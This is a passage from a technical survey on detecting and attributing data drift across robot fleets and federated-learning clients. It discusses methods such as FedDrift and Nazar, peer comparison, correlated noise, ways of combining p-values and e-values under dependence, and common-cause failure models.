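Secure aggregation offers no protection here, because the attacker needs only the average, not the individual models. Differential privacy could help, although Brunner and Montuoro did not test it. If it protected each customer's whole contribution with a total ε of 1, a competitor whose test had a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the shift at most 13.6% of the time, by the same inequality that limits detection of a faulty robot. With only two customers, however, the noise would have to be about as large as one customer's influence on the model, which might make the shared model too poor to be worth training.

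## Finding which units share a shift and why (2021–2026)

The private methods estimate how far a fleet's data has shifted overall. To repair the fleet, an operator also needs to know which robots share a shift and what those robots have in common.

Most research on grouping units comes from federated learning, the kind of joint training that the component supplier and its customers used. Each unit, called a client, trains a copy of a shared model on its own data. A server repeatedly averages the clients' weights and sends the result back.

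Clients' data can differ because of lasting differences between clients or because of drift, which is a change in one client's own data. For example, a robot in Oslo sees more snow than one in Rome every year, which is a lasting difference, while a rare snowfall in Rome is drift. Some papers call the lasting differences "distribution shift" and reserve "drift" for changes over time. A server that compares clients at a single moment can't tell drift from lasting differences, so it has to compare each client with its own past to find drift, and then compare the drifted clients with each other to find which ones share it.

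### Why one shared model fails

A change often reaches different clients at different times. *Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift* (Jothimurugesan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a phone keyboard that predicts the next word. After a news event, people start typing a new word after a familiar name, but some hear the news later than others, so for a while some phones need the new prediction while others still need the old one.

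In one of their tests, clients classify points by which side of a sine curve they lie on, and the drift swaps the two labels. When half the clients have switched, any single model averages 50% accuracy, because each answer is right for one half and wrong for the other. A single model retrained on only the latest data averaged 86.3% accuracy over the whole run, compared with 97.4% for a method that used several models.

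The same thing happens in real data. In satellite images from five world regions, the mix of buildings in Africa changed markedly in 2014, with fewer places of worship and more single-family houses, but the worldwide mix hardly changed. A model trained on all regions was then right 48% of the time in Africa and 66% elsewhere. A drift test on the server's average error has trouble detecting a local change, just as the pooled average had trouble with a sparse shift. In the tests with staggered drift, established server-side detectors did little or no better than simply forgetting old data.

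An alternative is to keep one model and restrain the devices that drift. In *Asynchronous Federated Learning for Sensor Data with Concept Drift* (Chen, Chai and colleagues, 2021), each device compares the shared model's score on new data with the average of up to 20 earlier scores. If the score has worsened significantly, the device increases a penalty that keeps its local model close to the shared one. This makes sense if the device has a broken camera, since it limits the damage to the other devices, but it is the wrong response to the first sign of a change that will soon reach the whole fleet.

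### FedDrift

Jothimurugesan and colleagues' method, FedDrift, maintains several models and assigns each client to the one that suits it best. At each time step t, a client tests every existing model on its newest data and records the lowest loss, $b_t$. It reports a drift to something new if

$$b_t - b_{t-1} > \delta$$

where δ is a fixed threshold. Using the lowest loss matters because a client may drift into conditions that other clients have already met. One of the existing models will then fit its new data well, so the client switches to that model and no alarm sounds.

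If several clients report something new in the same step, the server doesn't know whether they have all met the same change. A simpler version, FedDrift-Eager, assumes that they have and trains one new model for all of them. The full version gives each of these clients its own model and then looks for models to merge. Write $L_{ij}$ for the loss of model i on a sample of the data that belongs to model j. The distance between the two is

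$$D(i,j) = \max(L_{ij} - L_{ii},\; L_{ji} - L_{jj},\; 0)$$

which measures how much worse either model does on the other's data than on its own. The server merges the closest pair by averaging their weights, and continues until no two models are closer than δ. It measures the distance between merged groups by their most distant members, a cautious rule called hierarchical clustering with maximum linkage. The server repeats the search at every step, because two young models of the same conditions can look different until they have trained for longer.

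The main experiments used ten clients and ten time steps, with 500 new examples per client at each step. In the hardest experiment, the clients classified handwritten digits, and each new "concept" swapped the labels of two digits (1 and 2, for example). There were up to four concepts, and two could appear at once. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The "oracle" is an idealised method that is given the correct groups in advance.

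| Method | Sine curve, 2 concepts | Digits, 4 concepts | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no response to drift | 52.1 | 83.0 | 58.6 |
| One model, latest data only | 86.3 | 81.4 | 58.9 |
| FedDrift-Eager | 97.5 | 90.7 | 61.8 |
| FedDrift | 97.4 | 93.8 | 64.8 |
| Oracle | 98.5 | 94.3 | n/a |

FedDrift does much better than a single model, and comes close to the oracle, when the concepts contradict each other, but it does little or no better when they nearly agree. On a dataset where the drift only moves a boundary slightly, FedDrift scored 87.3% and retraining on the latest data scored 87.9%.

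For the two synthetic datasets, the table omits the steps when drift happens, on the grounds that no client could have adapted yet. This is reasonable for comparing training methods, but a monitor is meant to detect drift at those steps. The most direct evidence about detection is a single run that Jothimurugesan and colleagues describe in detail. Six of the ten clients drifted in the same step, each to one of two new concepts, and the local test caught five of the six. Two steps later, after several merges, there was exactly one model for each concept.

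The groups themselves can also be informative. In the satellite data, FedDrift moved Africa in 2014 to a model it had already created for Oceania, then gave Africa its own model two years later. An analyst could take the 2014 move as a hint that the two regions' buildings had become more alike, although the method does not identify why they matched.

### Other ways to recognise a shared drift

FedDrift requires every client to download and test every model, which takes a lot of bandwidth and computation in a large fleet. It also sends one client's local model to all the others, which raises privacy concerns. Other methods compare something smaller than whole models.

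*Concept Drift Detection in Federated Networked Systems* (Manias, Shaer and colleagues, 2021) detects drift from the weight updates that clients already produce. Each client compresses its updates to two or four numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the updates vary most. It then splits the compressed updates into two clusters and measures the distance between their centres. If nothing has changed, old and new updates mix and the centres lie close together. After a drift, the new updates form their own cluster. The server collects these distances during a normal period, and a client counts as drifted if its later distance is more than three standard deviations from that period's mean.

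Manias and colleagues simulated ten roadside units that classify traffic, using handwritten digits in place of vehicles. In four experiments with one, one, two and four drifted units, the method identified all eight. It apparently flagged none of the 32 healthy units, but a detector that falsely flags 9% of healthy units would do equally well 5% of the time. The threshold is also calculated from only ten distances. If these are independent and normally distributed, it would flag a healthy unit about 2% of the time, compared with 0.3% if the mean and standard deviation were known exactly. A ten-unit system would then average about one false flag every five checks.

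Peng and Tang (2025), in *FedDAA*, try to separate concept shift (which they call real drift) from changes in the inputs or in how often each label occurs. For each class, a client averages the model's outputs over its examples of that class. The server clusters these averages from all clients, and a client has undergone real drift if its old and new averages fall in different clusters. Such a client should discard its old data because the old labels are now wrong, while other clients should keep theirs.

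In tests that mixed all these kinds of drift, FedDAA averaged 66.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, compared with 58.2% for FedDrift and 66.6% for the oracle. Nearly all of FedDAA's gain over FedDrift came from better accuracy on old conditions. At the last step, when the current images were rotated by 240 degrees, the two differed by only about one point on those images, but on unrotated images FedDAA averaged 64% and FedDrift 34%. Fleets that face recurring conditions, such as winter, would benefit a lot from retaining accuracy in this way. However, Peng and Tang do not report how often the method labels a drift correctly, and a strong change in the inputs could also alter the model's average outputs.

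Li, Avdiukhin and colleagues (2026) designed *Fielding* for larger fleets and tested it with up to 5,078 emulated clients. By default, each client that detects drift sends the server only its label frequencies, and the server moves it to the group whose label frequencies are most similar. If two clients in the same group are then too far apart, the server regroups the whole fleet.

Fielding handles both sparse and dense drift by combining individual client moves with regrouping of the whole fleet. When Li, Avdiukhin and colleagues only moved clients one at a time, a large drift event left the groups more mixed than the fleet as a whole, because clients were joining groups that were themselves out of date. Regrouping everyone after every event caused needless reshuffling when drifts were small, and accuracy was sometimes 5% lower than with the combined method. Across three datasets with natural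 drift, Fielding improved final accuracy by 2.4% to 6.9%. In a small comparison with 50 clients, it reached FedDrift's final accuracy 1.67 times as fast.

Label frequencies take little data to send, but they miss some concept shifts. In the digit experiment, swapping the labels 1 and 2 leaves the frequencies almost unchanged because the two digits are about equally common. Li, Avdiukhin and colleagues suggest tracking the loss or the gradients instead, which takes more resources. Label frequencies also vary by chance. Fielding measures the distance between two clients by adding up the differences in their label frequencies, and its limit for regrouping starts at 0.1. Two clients with the same ten equally common labels and 1,000 examples each would differ by 0.11 on average through chance alone. The limit doubles when regrouping happens after two drift events in a row, so the method can recover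 from a limit that is too strict, but a regrouping doesn't necessarily indicate a real change.

*Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts* (Li, Fenoglio and colleagues, 2026) presents Feroma, a system in which each client summarises its data as a short profile, with noise added for privacy. The server compares this profile with those from the previous round and builds the client's next model mostly from the models whose profiles are closest, without using alarms or fixed groups. A new client without labels can still compute part of the profile and receive the best-matching model.

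Averaged over many kinds and speeds of artificial drift, Feroma scored 90.7% on handwritten digits, and the best older method scored 76.6%. FedDrift scored 57.0%, below the 71.8% of plain averaging, probably because the clients' data changed every one, two or four rounds and left its new models too little time to train. On the two real-world datasets, Feroma scored only slightly higher than FedDrift, with 72.4% against 72.3% on chest X-rays and 42.4% against 42.1% on pictures of office and household objects. FedDrift needed too many resources to run with 50 or 100 clients, so Feroma's stronger advantage may be that it can run at that scale.

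### What accuracy leaves out

FedDrift, FedDAA, the default version of Fielding, and Chen and colleagues' local test all need labels for recent data. A phone keyboard gets labels automatically when the user types the next word, but a robot that identifies objects usually doesn't. Feroma can match a new client without labels, but Li, Fenoglio and colleagues acknowledge that matching this way can't detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

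These papers also evaluate their methods mainly by the accuracy of the resulting models, and give little or no information about false alarms and detection delay. A rough calculation for FedDrift shows how much the false alarm rate can depend on sample size. Suppose the loss is the error rate, a model is wrong on 10% of examples, and δ is 0.04, a value that worked well on all the datasets. Chance alone then triggers a client's alarm about 1.5% of the time with 500 examples per step, and 39% of the time with 20, as for the robots in the first fleet example.

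FedDrift can tolerate many of these false alarms because a client that splits off for no reason will usually have data that suit its old model, so the server can merge the two models again. The accuracy barely suffers, but an operator who sent a technician after each alarm would waste a lot of visits. The test can also miss gradual drift because it compares each step only with the previous one. A loss that rises by 0.03 per step never triggers it, even though the loss is 0.15 higher after five steps. Retraining might keep the loss down, but a CUSUM would detect such a slow change better because it adds up the small rises.

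### Nazar

*Nazar* (Hao, Karayanni and colleagues, 2023) addresses both the shortage of labels and the question of what causes a shift. The system monitors image classifiers on phones, cars and similar devices, and looks for conditions that the affected devices share, such as snow or a particular city.

After each prediction, the detector on each device flags the image as drifted if the model's confidence (the largest softmax output) is below 0.9. Hao and colleagues compared this with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on batches of confidence scores. The batch test was slightly better for batches of more than four images and worse for smaller ones. They still chose the threshold because a batch test requires extra decisions, such as how long to wait for a device that takes few pictures and whether to mix pictures from different days.

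The threshold is a poor detector of drift in a single image. On a test set of half clean and half corrupted images, its best F1 score, which balances missed drifts against false flags, was 0.73, while flagging every image would have scored 0.67. But flags pooled across a fleet can still reveal drift. For example, a detector that flags 80% of corrupted images and 40% of clean ones also scores 0.73, and with 50 independent images of each kind, the difference between those rates is 4.5 times its standard error.

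Each device sends the flag to a central database, the *drift log*, along with details such as the time, the device's identity, its location and the model version. The server adds the weather from an outside service. Devices also upload a sample of their input images, 1% by default, which the server later uses to adapt the model. Uploading images gives up some of the privacy that federated learning protects, and Hao and colleagues leave better protection to future work.

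The server then searches the log in three stages:

- **Itemset mining** looks for combinations of up to three attributes that often occur with a flag. A combination must appear in at least 1% of the log and account for at least 1% of the flags. The detector must have flagged at least 51% of the entries with those attributes (Nazar calls this share the *confidence* of the combination), and at least 1.1 times as large a share of them as of the other entries. This last ratio, the *risk ratio*, determines the ranking.
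- **Set reduction** removes redundant combinations. "Snow in New York" is a special case of "snow", so if both qualify and "snow" ranks higher, the server files the narrower combination under the broader one.
- **Counterfactual analysis** asks whether a lower-ranked cause still matters once a higher-ranked one has explained its share. The server changes all the flags that belong to the higher-ranked cause to "no drift" and checks whether the lower-ranked cause still passes the four limits. If it doesn't, the server tries the narrower combinations filed under it.

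### A drift log with two suspects

Suppose a fleet of delivery robots uses two camera models, A and B, and most of the B cameras happen to be in a rainy city. The log has 1,000 entries:

| Weather | Camera | Images | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | B | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| Rain | A | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Dry | B | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Dry | A | 500 | 50 | 10% |

The detector flagged 80% of the images taken in rain and 10% of the others, so rain has a risk ratio of 8. Camera B also looks like a possible cause, with a risk ratio of 2.9, because the detector flagged 250 of camera B's 400 images (62.5%) and 130 of camera A's 600 (21.7%). An operator who looked only at the cameras might recall camera B.

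Rain with camera B has a risk ratio of 4 and rain with camera A has one of 2.4, so both combinations also pass the limits. Set reduction groups them under "rain", leaving only rain and camera B. Counterfactual analysis then removes the 320 rain flags, which leaves camera B with 10 flags in 400 images, or 2.5%. Because this is far below 51%, the server drops camera B and reports only rain. The table confirms this result, since the two cameras have identical rates in the same weather.

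Now suppose camera B does have a fault, and the detector flags 60 of its 100 dry images. Rain still ranks first. After the server removes the rain flags, camera B has 60 flags in 400 images, or 15%, and fails again, because the 300 rainy images still count in the total. In the last step, "dry weather with camera B" has a rate of 60% and passes, so the server reports it as a second cause.

If the fault is milder and the detector flags 40 of the 100 dry images, Nazar misses it because no combination that isolates the fault reaches 51%. Yet camera B's rate in dry weather is four times camera A's, a difference of 7.7 standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The 51% limit filters effects by size without testing whether they are real. It keeps the list of causes short, which suits a system that builds a new model for each one, but an operator looking for weak shifts should compare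 the cameras within each type of weather.

If every B camera were in the rain and every A camera were in the dry, no analysis of the log could separate the effect of the camera from the effect of the rain. The operator would have to move some robots or swap some cameras. The log also has to record the attribute that caused the shift. Hao and colleagues give the example of a faulty lens from one manufacturer. If the log doesn't record who made the lens, Nazar may attribute the shift to the phone model or the location.

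### Adapting to each cause

For each cause that survives, the server adapts the model to the uploaded images that share it. It uses TENT, a method that needs no labels because it adjusts the model to make its predictions more confident. Only the batch normalisation layers change. In one common network, these take up 0.4 of 92 megabytes, so a device can store several versions. For each new image, the device picks the version whose attributes match best.

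Hao and colleagues tested this on animal photographs with 16 kinds of corruption, giving the system the true cause of each. The original model was right 38.7% of the time. One model adapted to everything at once reached 42.4%, and separate models for each cause reached 61.5%. A wrong diagnosis can greatly reduce accuracy. The model adapted to fog scored 66.7% on foggy images, but 16.4% on other corruptions and 26.8% on clean images.

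The search for causes was tested in eight scenarios, with different combinations of rain, snow and fog over 14 simulated days. The scores measured how well the groups that the system found matched the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The full three-stage search scored 1 in seven scenarios and 0.874 in the other, where snow was the only cause. Itemset mining alone scored as low as 0.773. In the one scenario without drift, the system correctly found no cause, but one 14-day trial gives little information about how often false causes would appear over a year.

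The final test used 27,604 images from cars in European cities. Across three network sizes, Nazar's average accuracy was 10.1% to 19.4% higher than that of a single model adapted continually to all the data. Leaving out set reduction and counterfactual analysis reduced accuracy by 1.3% to 9.7% and produced many more model versions. A full cycle took about 50 minutes, including 46 seconds to search for causes.

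Hao and colleagues added artificial rain, snow and fog to real photographs to match historical weather records. By default, every image from a rainy day received rain, so the weather column in the log described the images almost perfectly. On a real street, the rain may have stopped an hour ago, and a weather service may report the conditions at an airport some distance away. Such errors would make rainy and dry entries harder to tell apart and the true cause harder to find. Nazar also lost its advantage in a test on animal photographs where a few species dominated each location, although adapting less often, on larger batches, restored a small lead.

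### Judging one unit against its peers

Most of these methods compare a unit with its own past or with the data its model was trained on. A fleet also lets operators compare a unit with others at the same moment. Ohlsson, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Scalable Anomaly Detection in Large Homogenous Populations*, apply this to aircraft. In a healthy aircraft, the angle at which the wing meets the air depends roughly linearly on quantities such as mass and the position of the control surfaces. Aircraft of the same type should have nearly the same coefficients, so one with different coefficients probably has a fault.

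Nobody needs to know the normal coefficients in advance, because the method estimates them while it looks for the exceptions. Trying every possible set of three faulty aircraft in a fleet of 200 would take 1.3 million separate fits. Ohlsson and colleagues instead solve a single problem:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t} \left(y_i(t) - \varphi_i(t)^{\top}\theta_i\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \theta - \theta_i \rVert$$

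Here $y_i(t)$ is the angle for aircraft i on flight t, $\varphi_i(t)$ contains the other measurements, $\theta_i$ is the aircraft's own set of coefficients and θ is the fleet's. The first sum favors a good fit, and the second penalizes differences between each aircraft's coefficients and the fleet's. Because the penalty is proportional to the size of the difference and not to its square, an aircraft's coefficients differ from the fleet's only if the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty. Most aircraft end up with exactly the fleet's coefficients, and the rest are suspected of being anomalous. The aircraft can share the computation without exchanging their flight data.

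In a simulation of 200 aircraft with 500 flights each, the method picked out the three faulty aircraft and no others. This was an easy test. Ohlsson and colleagues set λ so that the method would select exactly three aircraft, which assumes that the operator knows how many are faulty. The faults were also very large, with one coefficient averaging 0.8 in healthy aircraft (standard deviation 0.2) and 3.5 in faulty ones.

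Comparing each robot with its peers cancels whatever affects the whole fleet equally. If winter raises every robot's drift score by the same amount, the differences between robots stay the same even though each robot has departed from its own past. Subtracting the average of 99 other robots' scores from one robot's score increases the variance by only 1% if their errors are independent. But peer comparison also hides shifts shared by the whole fleet, so operators need to compare each robot with its own past as well. A robot that departs from both its past and its peers probably has a fault of its own, while a fleet whose members all depart from their past together has probably encountered a common change.

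Peers are a fair standard only if they do similar work in similar conditions. Robots in a swarm move differently depending on where the others are, so *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel, 2025) judges each robot's movement in context. The robots spread out to monitor an area, and the task is to find one that secretly tries to take control of part of it. A neural network learns from simulations of normal behaviour how likely each movement is, given the shape of the area and the positions of the other robots. A robot that keeps making unlikely movements comes under suspicion.

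The best version caught at least 80% of each of several types of intruder, including ones that moved in small steps to avoid detection, and wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of normal robots. Experiments on physical robots gave similar results. At a rate just under 5%, a fleet of 100 normal robots could still produce almost five false alarms. The method looks for individual intruders, so it doesn't test whether conditions have changed for the whole swarm.

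No published experiment seems to pool drift scores from a fleet of physical robots and measure both false alarms and detection delay. The 96 phone-packaging robots pooled their experience to train a better model, and Jadhav and colleagues replayed recordings from real robot arms, but neither study ran such a test. A fleet like the phone-packaging one would suit it well. At one local fault every 22 minutes, the fleet would supply about 65 faults in 24 hours of operation, and the operator could create a fleet-wide shift on any chosen date by changing the lighting.

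## What dependence between units does to pooled evidence

Most of the calculations so far treat the robots as independent, but robots in a real fleet share weather, networks and software. This causes two problems. Correlated noise makes the robots' scores rise and fall together even when nothing has changed, so an aggregator that assumes independence overestimates its evidence. Correlated harm occurs when one *common cause*, such as a faulty update or a storm, disables many robots at once. Better statistics can correct the overestimate, but they can't stop a faulty update from disabling the fleet.

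### The effective number of units

Suppose N robots each report a score with variance σ², and every pair of scores has correlation r. The variance of their sum consists of N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the fleet average:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,\bigl[1 + (N-1)\,r\bigr]$$

Independent robots would give σ²/N, so the bracket measures how much the correlation inflates the variance. Dividing N by the bracket gives the *effective number of units*, which is the number of independent robots whose average would be equally precise:

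$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\,r}$$

The formula comes from survey statistics. Interviewers save money by visiting several households in the same village, but neighbours tend to resemble each other. Leslie Kish named the inflation factor the "design effect" in 1965, according to *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design* by Kalton, Brick and Lê. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri use the same equal-correlation model within each cluster and assume no correlation between clusters in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*.

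The table applies the formula to 1,000 robots. The last column gives the actual false-alarm rate of Stouffer's sum of z-scores when the threshold is set for a 5% rate under the assumption of independence.

| Correlation r | Effective number of units | Real false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 0.001 | 500 | 12% |
| 0.01 | 91 | 31% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 41% |

With r = 0.01, Stouffer's sum has a variance of 10.99 instead of 1, and a standard deviation of 3.3. The usual threshold of 1.645 is only half a standard deviation above the mean, and a normal variable exceeds that level 31% of the time. Adding robots doesn't help much, because the effective number of independent robots can never exceed 1/r, which is 100 here, even in a fleet of a million.

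Detecting a correlation this small from one pair of robots' daily scores would take about 170 years. But averaging scores across the fleet cancels most of the robots' individual noise and none of their shared noise. If each z-score is the sum of a shared part with standard deviation 0.1 and an individual part with standard deviation 0.995, averaging over 1,000 robots reduces the individual part's standard deviation to 0.03 and leaves the shared part's at 0.1.

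In household surveys, Kalton and colleagues report correlations near zero for age and sex, and of 0.03 to 0.05 for some other variables. The correlation can be much higher for a variable such as access to a clinic, which is the same for everyone in a village. The correlation in a fleet will also differ from score to score, so an operator has to measure it separately for image brightness and failed grasps.

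Correlation reduces the effective number of units less when it is local. Suppose the 1,000 robots work in 20 cities, with 50 in each, and r is 0.05 within a city and zero between cities. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, which leaves 290 effective units, compared with 20 if r were 0.05 across the whole fleet. For cities of unequal size, Kalton and colleagues replace the cluster size with a weighted average, calculated as the sum of the squared sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. If one city has half the fleet and the other 19 share the rest equally, the effective number falls to 71.

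The simplest correction is to measure how much Stouffer's sum varies from day to day in normal operation and raise the threshold to match. For r = 0.01, the threshold becomes 5.45. If every robot's z-score moves by 0.3, the fleet detects the shift 89% of the time, slightly less often than 100 independent robots would. Estimating the variance from thirty ordinary days gives a standard error of about 26%, but a baseline recorded in summer may badly underestimate the shared noise in winter.

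Some of these "false" alarms have a real cause. On a foggy day, every robot's images change, and if the training data contained no fog, that change is a distribution shift. An operator has to decide which shared changes count as normal variation before removing them.

### Removing the shared part

When two streams share the same noise, subtracting one from the other cancels it. *Active Hypothesis Testing for Correlated Combinatorial Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses this idea in a monitoring algorithm that can take only a limited number of measurements. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of which streams are anomalous and uses the known correlations to choose comparisons that cancel shared noise, making the anomalies easier to detect.

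Subtracting one other robot's score is rarely worthwhile, though, because it adds that robot's individual noise. The difference between two scores has variance 2σ²(1 − r), which is smaller than σ² only if r is above one half. Subtracting the peer average, as in the aircraft example, avoids this problem. If the peers work in the same city on the same day, it hides only shifts that affect the whole city.

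An operator can also estimate the shared part from its causes by recording rain, temperature and light, fitting their effect on the scores during normal weeks, and subtracting the predicted effect. If the weather explains 90% of the shared variance, the correlation falls from 0.01 to about 0.001 and the effective number of units rises from 91 to about 500. The subtraction preserves a fleet-wide shift unrelated to the weather. However, if the robots' batteries start to fail in the cold, a model that the operator keeps refitting may learn to treat the failures as a normal effect of temperature.

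An operator who knows which robots may be dependent, but not how strongly, can still use that knowledge. *Distribution-free root cause analysis* (2026), which looks for the stream where a problem began, uses the Bonferroni correction when any streams might depend on each other. When the dependence is local, it divides the streams into groups whose members are independent. In the example with 20 cities, the aggregator could form 50 groups, each with one robot from every city, then use Stouffer's method within each group and apply the Bonferroni correction across the 50 results. If every z-score moved by 0.3, this would detect the shift about 81% of the time, compared with about 15% for the Bonferroni correction on 1,000 separate robots. With an accurate estimate of r, the corrected Stouffer sum would almost always detect it.

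### Rules that hold under any dependence

The Bonferroni correction stays valid under any dependence between units because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. It has low power against shifts spread across many units, so statisticians have looked for ways to average p-values that are also valid under any dependence.

*Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2012) shows that twice the arithmetic mean of a set of p-values is a valid p-value under any dependence between them, and so is e (2.718) times the geometric mean. The harmonic mean of K p-values must be multiplied by about 1.7 ln K for K ≥ 50, which is 11.7 for 1,000 robots.

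These factors make the averages very insensitive to weak shifts. Fisher's method is equivalent to a test on the geometric mean of the p-values, and for 100 independent robots it raises an alarm when that mean falls below 0.31. The version that allows any dependence raises an alarm only when it falls below 0.018. The arithmetic mean has to fall below 0.025, which in a large fleet happens only if every robot's z-score moves by about 2.8. One robot chosen in advance would detect a shift that large 87% of the time on its own.

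A rule that is valid under any dependence has to be this cautious, because all the robots might record the same data. A thousand copies of one p-value contain no more evidence than one copy, so the rule can't count agreement between robots as additional evidence.

E-values, whose expected value is at most one when nothing has changed, are simpler to combine. The average of any number of e-values is also an e-value, however the units depend on each other, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. Raising an alarm when the average reaches 20 therefore gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

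Unlike the average, the product of e-values can become invalid when the robots' data are dependent. Suppose that, when nothing has changed, a robot's e-value is 2 or 0 with equal probability. With ten independent robots, the product is 1,024 with probability 1/1,024 and otherwise zero, so its expected value is one. If all ten robots record the same data, the product is 1,024 half the time, and its expected value is 512. The product would then cross an alarm threshold of 20 half the time even though nothing had changed, while the average would still be 2 or 0 and never reach the threshold.

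Vovk and Wang (2019) proved in *E-values* that no rule that treats all units alike and allows any dependence between them can give a combined e-value above one that exceeds the average. But the average is weak against sparse shifts, because it divides one robot's evidence by the size of the fleet. If one robot in a fleet of 1,000 has changed, that robot needs an e-value of about 20,000 to bring the average to 20. Even with a bet tuned perfectly to the size of the shift, that takes a z-score of 4.45, compared with 3.89 for the Bonferroni correction.

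A weak dense shift doesn't bring the average to 20 in one day either. If every z-score moves by 0.3 and each robot uses the e-value exp(z − 1/2), the average rises only to about 1.35. But the aggregator can multiply the daily averages, and their product reaches 20 after about ten days. This allows any dependence between robots on the same day, but each day's e-values must be fair given all the robots' earlier data, a condition Dandapanthula and Ramdas also impose. A rainy week would violate this condition if yesterday's rain makes high scores more likely today.

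### Harmonic-mean and Cauchy tests

Two popular methods aim for a compromise between the Bonferroni correction and a full average. The harmonic-mean test averages 1/p and raises an alarm when the result exceeds 1/α. The Cauchy combination test does the same with a different transformation:

$$T = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \tan\bigl(\pi\,(\tfrac{1}{2} - p_i)\bigr)$$

The Cauchy combination test raises an alarm when its statistic T exceeds the value that a single p-value of α would give, which is 6.3 for α = 0.05. The Cauchy and harmonic mean methods both turn very small p-values into very large numbers. For example, a p-value of 0.0001 contributes 10,000 to the harmonic sum, while one of 0.5 contributes 2. The few smallest p-values therefore largely determine the result, and the correlations among the rest matter little.

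The theory behind the harmonic-mean and Cauchy tests concerns a fixed number of p-values and a significance level that shrinks towards zero. Chakraborty, Guo and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Universal Calibration of Heavy-tailed Combination Tests* that, in this limit, the harmonic-mean test has the intended false-alarm rate under a very broad class of dependence. The Cauchy test never exceeds the intended rate in this limit but often falls below it, which reduces its power.

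A fleet of 1,000 robots tested at 5% is far from that limit. By a standard approximation, the uncorrected harmonic-mean test gives about 9% false alarms even when the robots are independent. This is much better than the 31% from an uncorrected Stouffer sum at r = 0.01, but a firm guarantee still requires the factor of 11.7. 1/p is not an e-value, because its expected value is infinite. The Cauchy test is exact for independent robots, but with one-sided tests a p-value of 0.9999 contributes −3,183 and cancels one of 0.0001. Gui, Jiang and Wang (2023) therefore examine a version that limits the negative values in *Aggregating Dependent Signals with Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests*.

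Gui and colleagues also question how much power these tests gain over the Bonferroni correction. If each pair of scores is jointly normal and not perfectly correlated, both tests become equivalent to Bonferroni as the significance level shrinks, and simulations suggest this can happen at moderately small levels. The tests had much more power than Bonferroni when the scores followed a multivariate t-distribution, where extreme values tend to occur together. Fleet scores can behave this way if the aggregator divides them all by the same noise estimate, because an underestimate inflates every score at once.

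Other merging rules may still have room for improvement. *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (Vovk, Wang and Wang, 2020) strengthens some classic rules without losing validity, and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that every rule for arbitrary dependence that can't be strengthened further works by merging e-values. But most fleets have months of data from normal operation, and Chakraborty and colleagues note that estimating the dependence from raw data can increase power. For an established fleet, a Stouffer sum with a measured variance, run alongside the Bonferroni correction, looks better. The rules for arbitrary dependence suit a new fleet, or one whose shared conditions have changed.

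### When one cause disables many units

Reliability engineers studied correlated failures long before robot fleets were deployed, because backup equipment is of little use if it fails together with the equipment it backs up. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, separate a shared failure into a root cause and a *coupling factor*, which is what makes several items vulnerable to that cause. Their examples include the same design, hardware, software, maintenance staff and location, most of which robots in a fleet share by definition.

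The most widely used model is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It divides an item's failure rate λ into an independent part and a shared part:

$$\lambda = (1-\beta)\,\lambda + \beta\,\lambda$$

Here β is the fraction of an item's failures that come from a common cause, and the model assumes that a common cause disables every item. Take two gas detectors, either of which can trigger a shutdown, and suppose that engineers test them at intervals of τ and find any hidden failures then. The average probability that both are out of action when gas leaks is about

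$$\frac{\bigl[(1-\beta)\,\lambda\tau\bigr]^2}{3} + \frac{\beta\,\lambda\tau}{2}$$

If each detector has a 1% chance of failing between tests (λτ = 0.01), a single detector is out of action 1 time in 200. Two detectors would both be out of action 1 time in 30,000 if they failed independently, but 1 time in 3,600 if 5% of failures disabled both at once (β = 5%). Adding a third detector would improve this only to about 1 in 4,000, because it would not reduce the failures that disable all the detectors together.

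β, the share of each robot's failures that hit the whole fleet at once, barely affects the average number of failures but greatly affects the worst day. Suppose each of 1,000 robots fails once every 100 days, so that about ten fail each day. If the failures were independent, 100 failures in one day would essentially never happen. With β = 5%, the average is still ten a day, but all 1,000 robots fail together about once every five and a half years. The chance of no such event in the first year is 83%, so a year without one is weak evidence that β is small.

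Engineers therefore often estimate β from checklists. The one in the safety standard IEC 61508 has 37 questions and gives values of 0.5% to 5% for the logic that controls a safety system, and 1% to 10% for sensors and final elements such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the scores seem somewhat arbitrary and that many of the questions are ambiguous. The ranges are a poor guide to a fleet that runs one learned model, because every robot has the same flaws and will show them whenever it meets the conditions that trigger them.

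Assuming that every unit fails is often too pessimistic for a fleet, since a storm usually affects one region. The 1977 binomial failure rate model instead assumes that shocks arrive at random and disable each exposed unit with some probability. Modelling known causes such as power failures and floods separately is better still, where data on them exist.

The timing of failures determines whether monitoring can help. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish shocks, which disable items at the same moment, from stresses such as heat, humidity or vibration, which make items fail over a period. A pooled monitor can detect rising stress after the first few failures and warn the operator in time to protect the remaining units. It can't warn the operator before a sudden shock, and a shock that cuts the network also stops the reports, so an aggregator should treat silence from many units at once as an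 alarm. Driverless-car fleets had shared failures like these in 2025 and 2026.

### A staged rollout as an experiment

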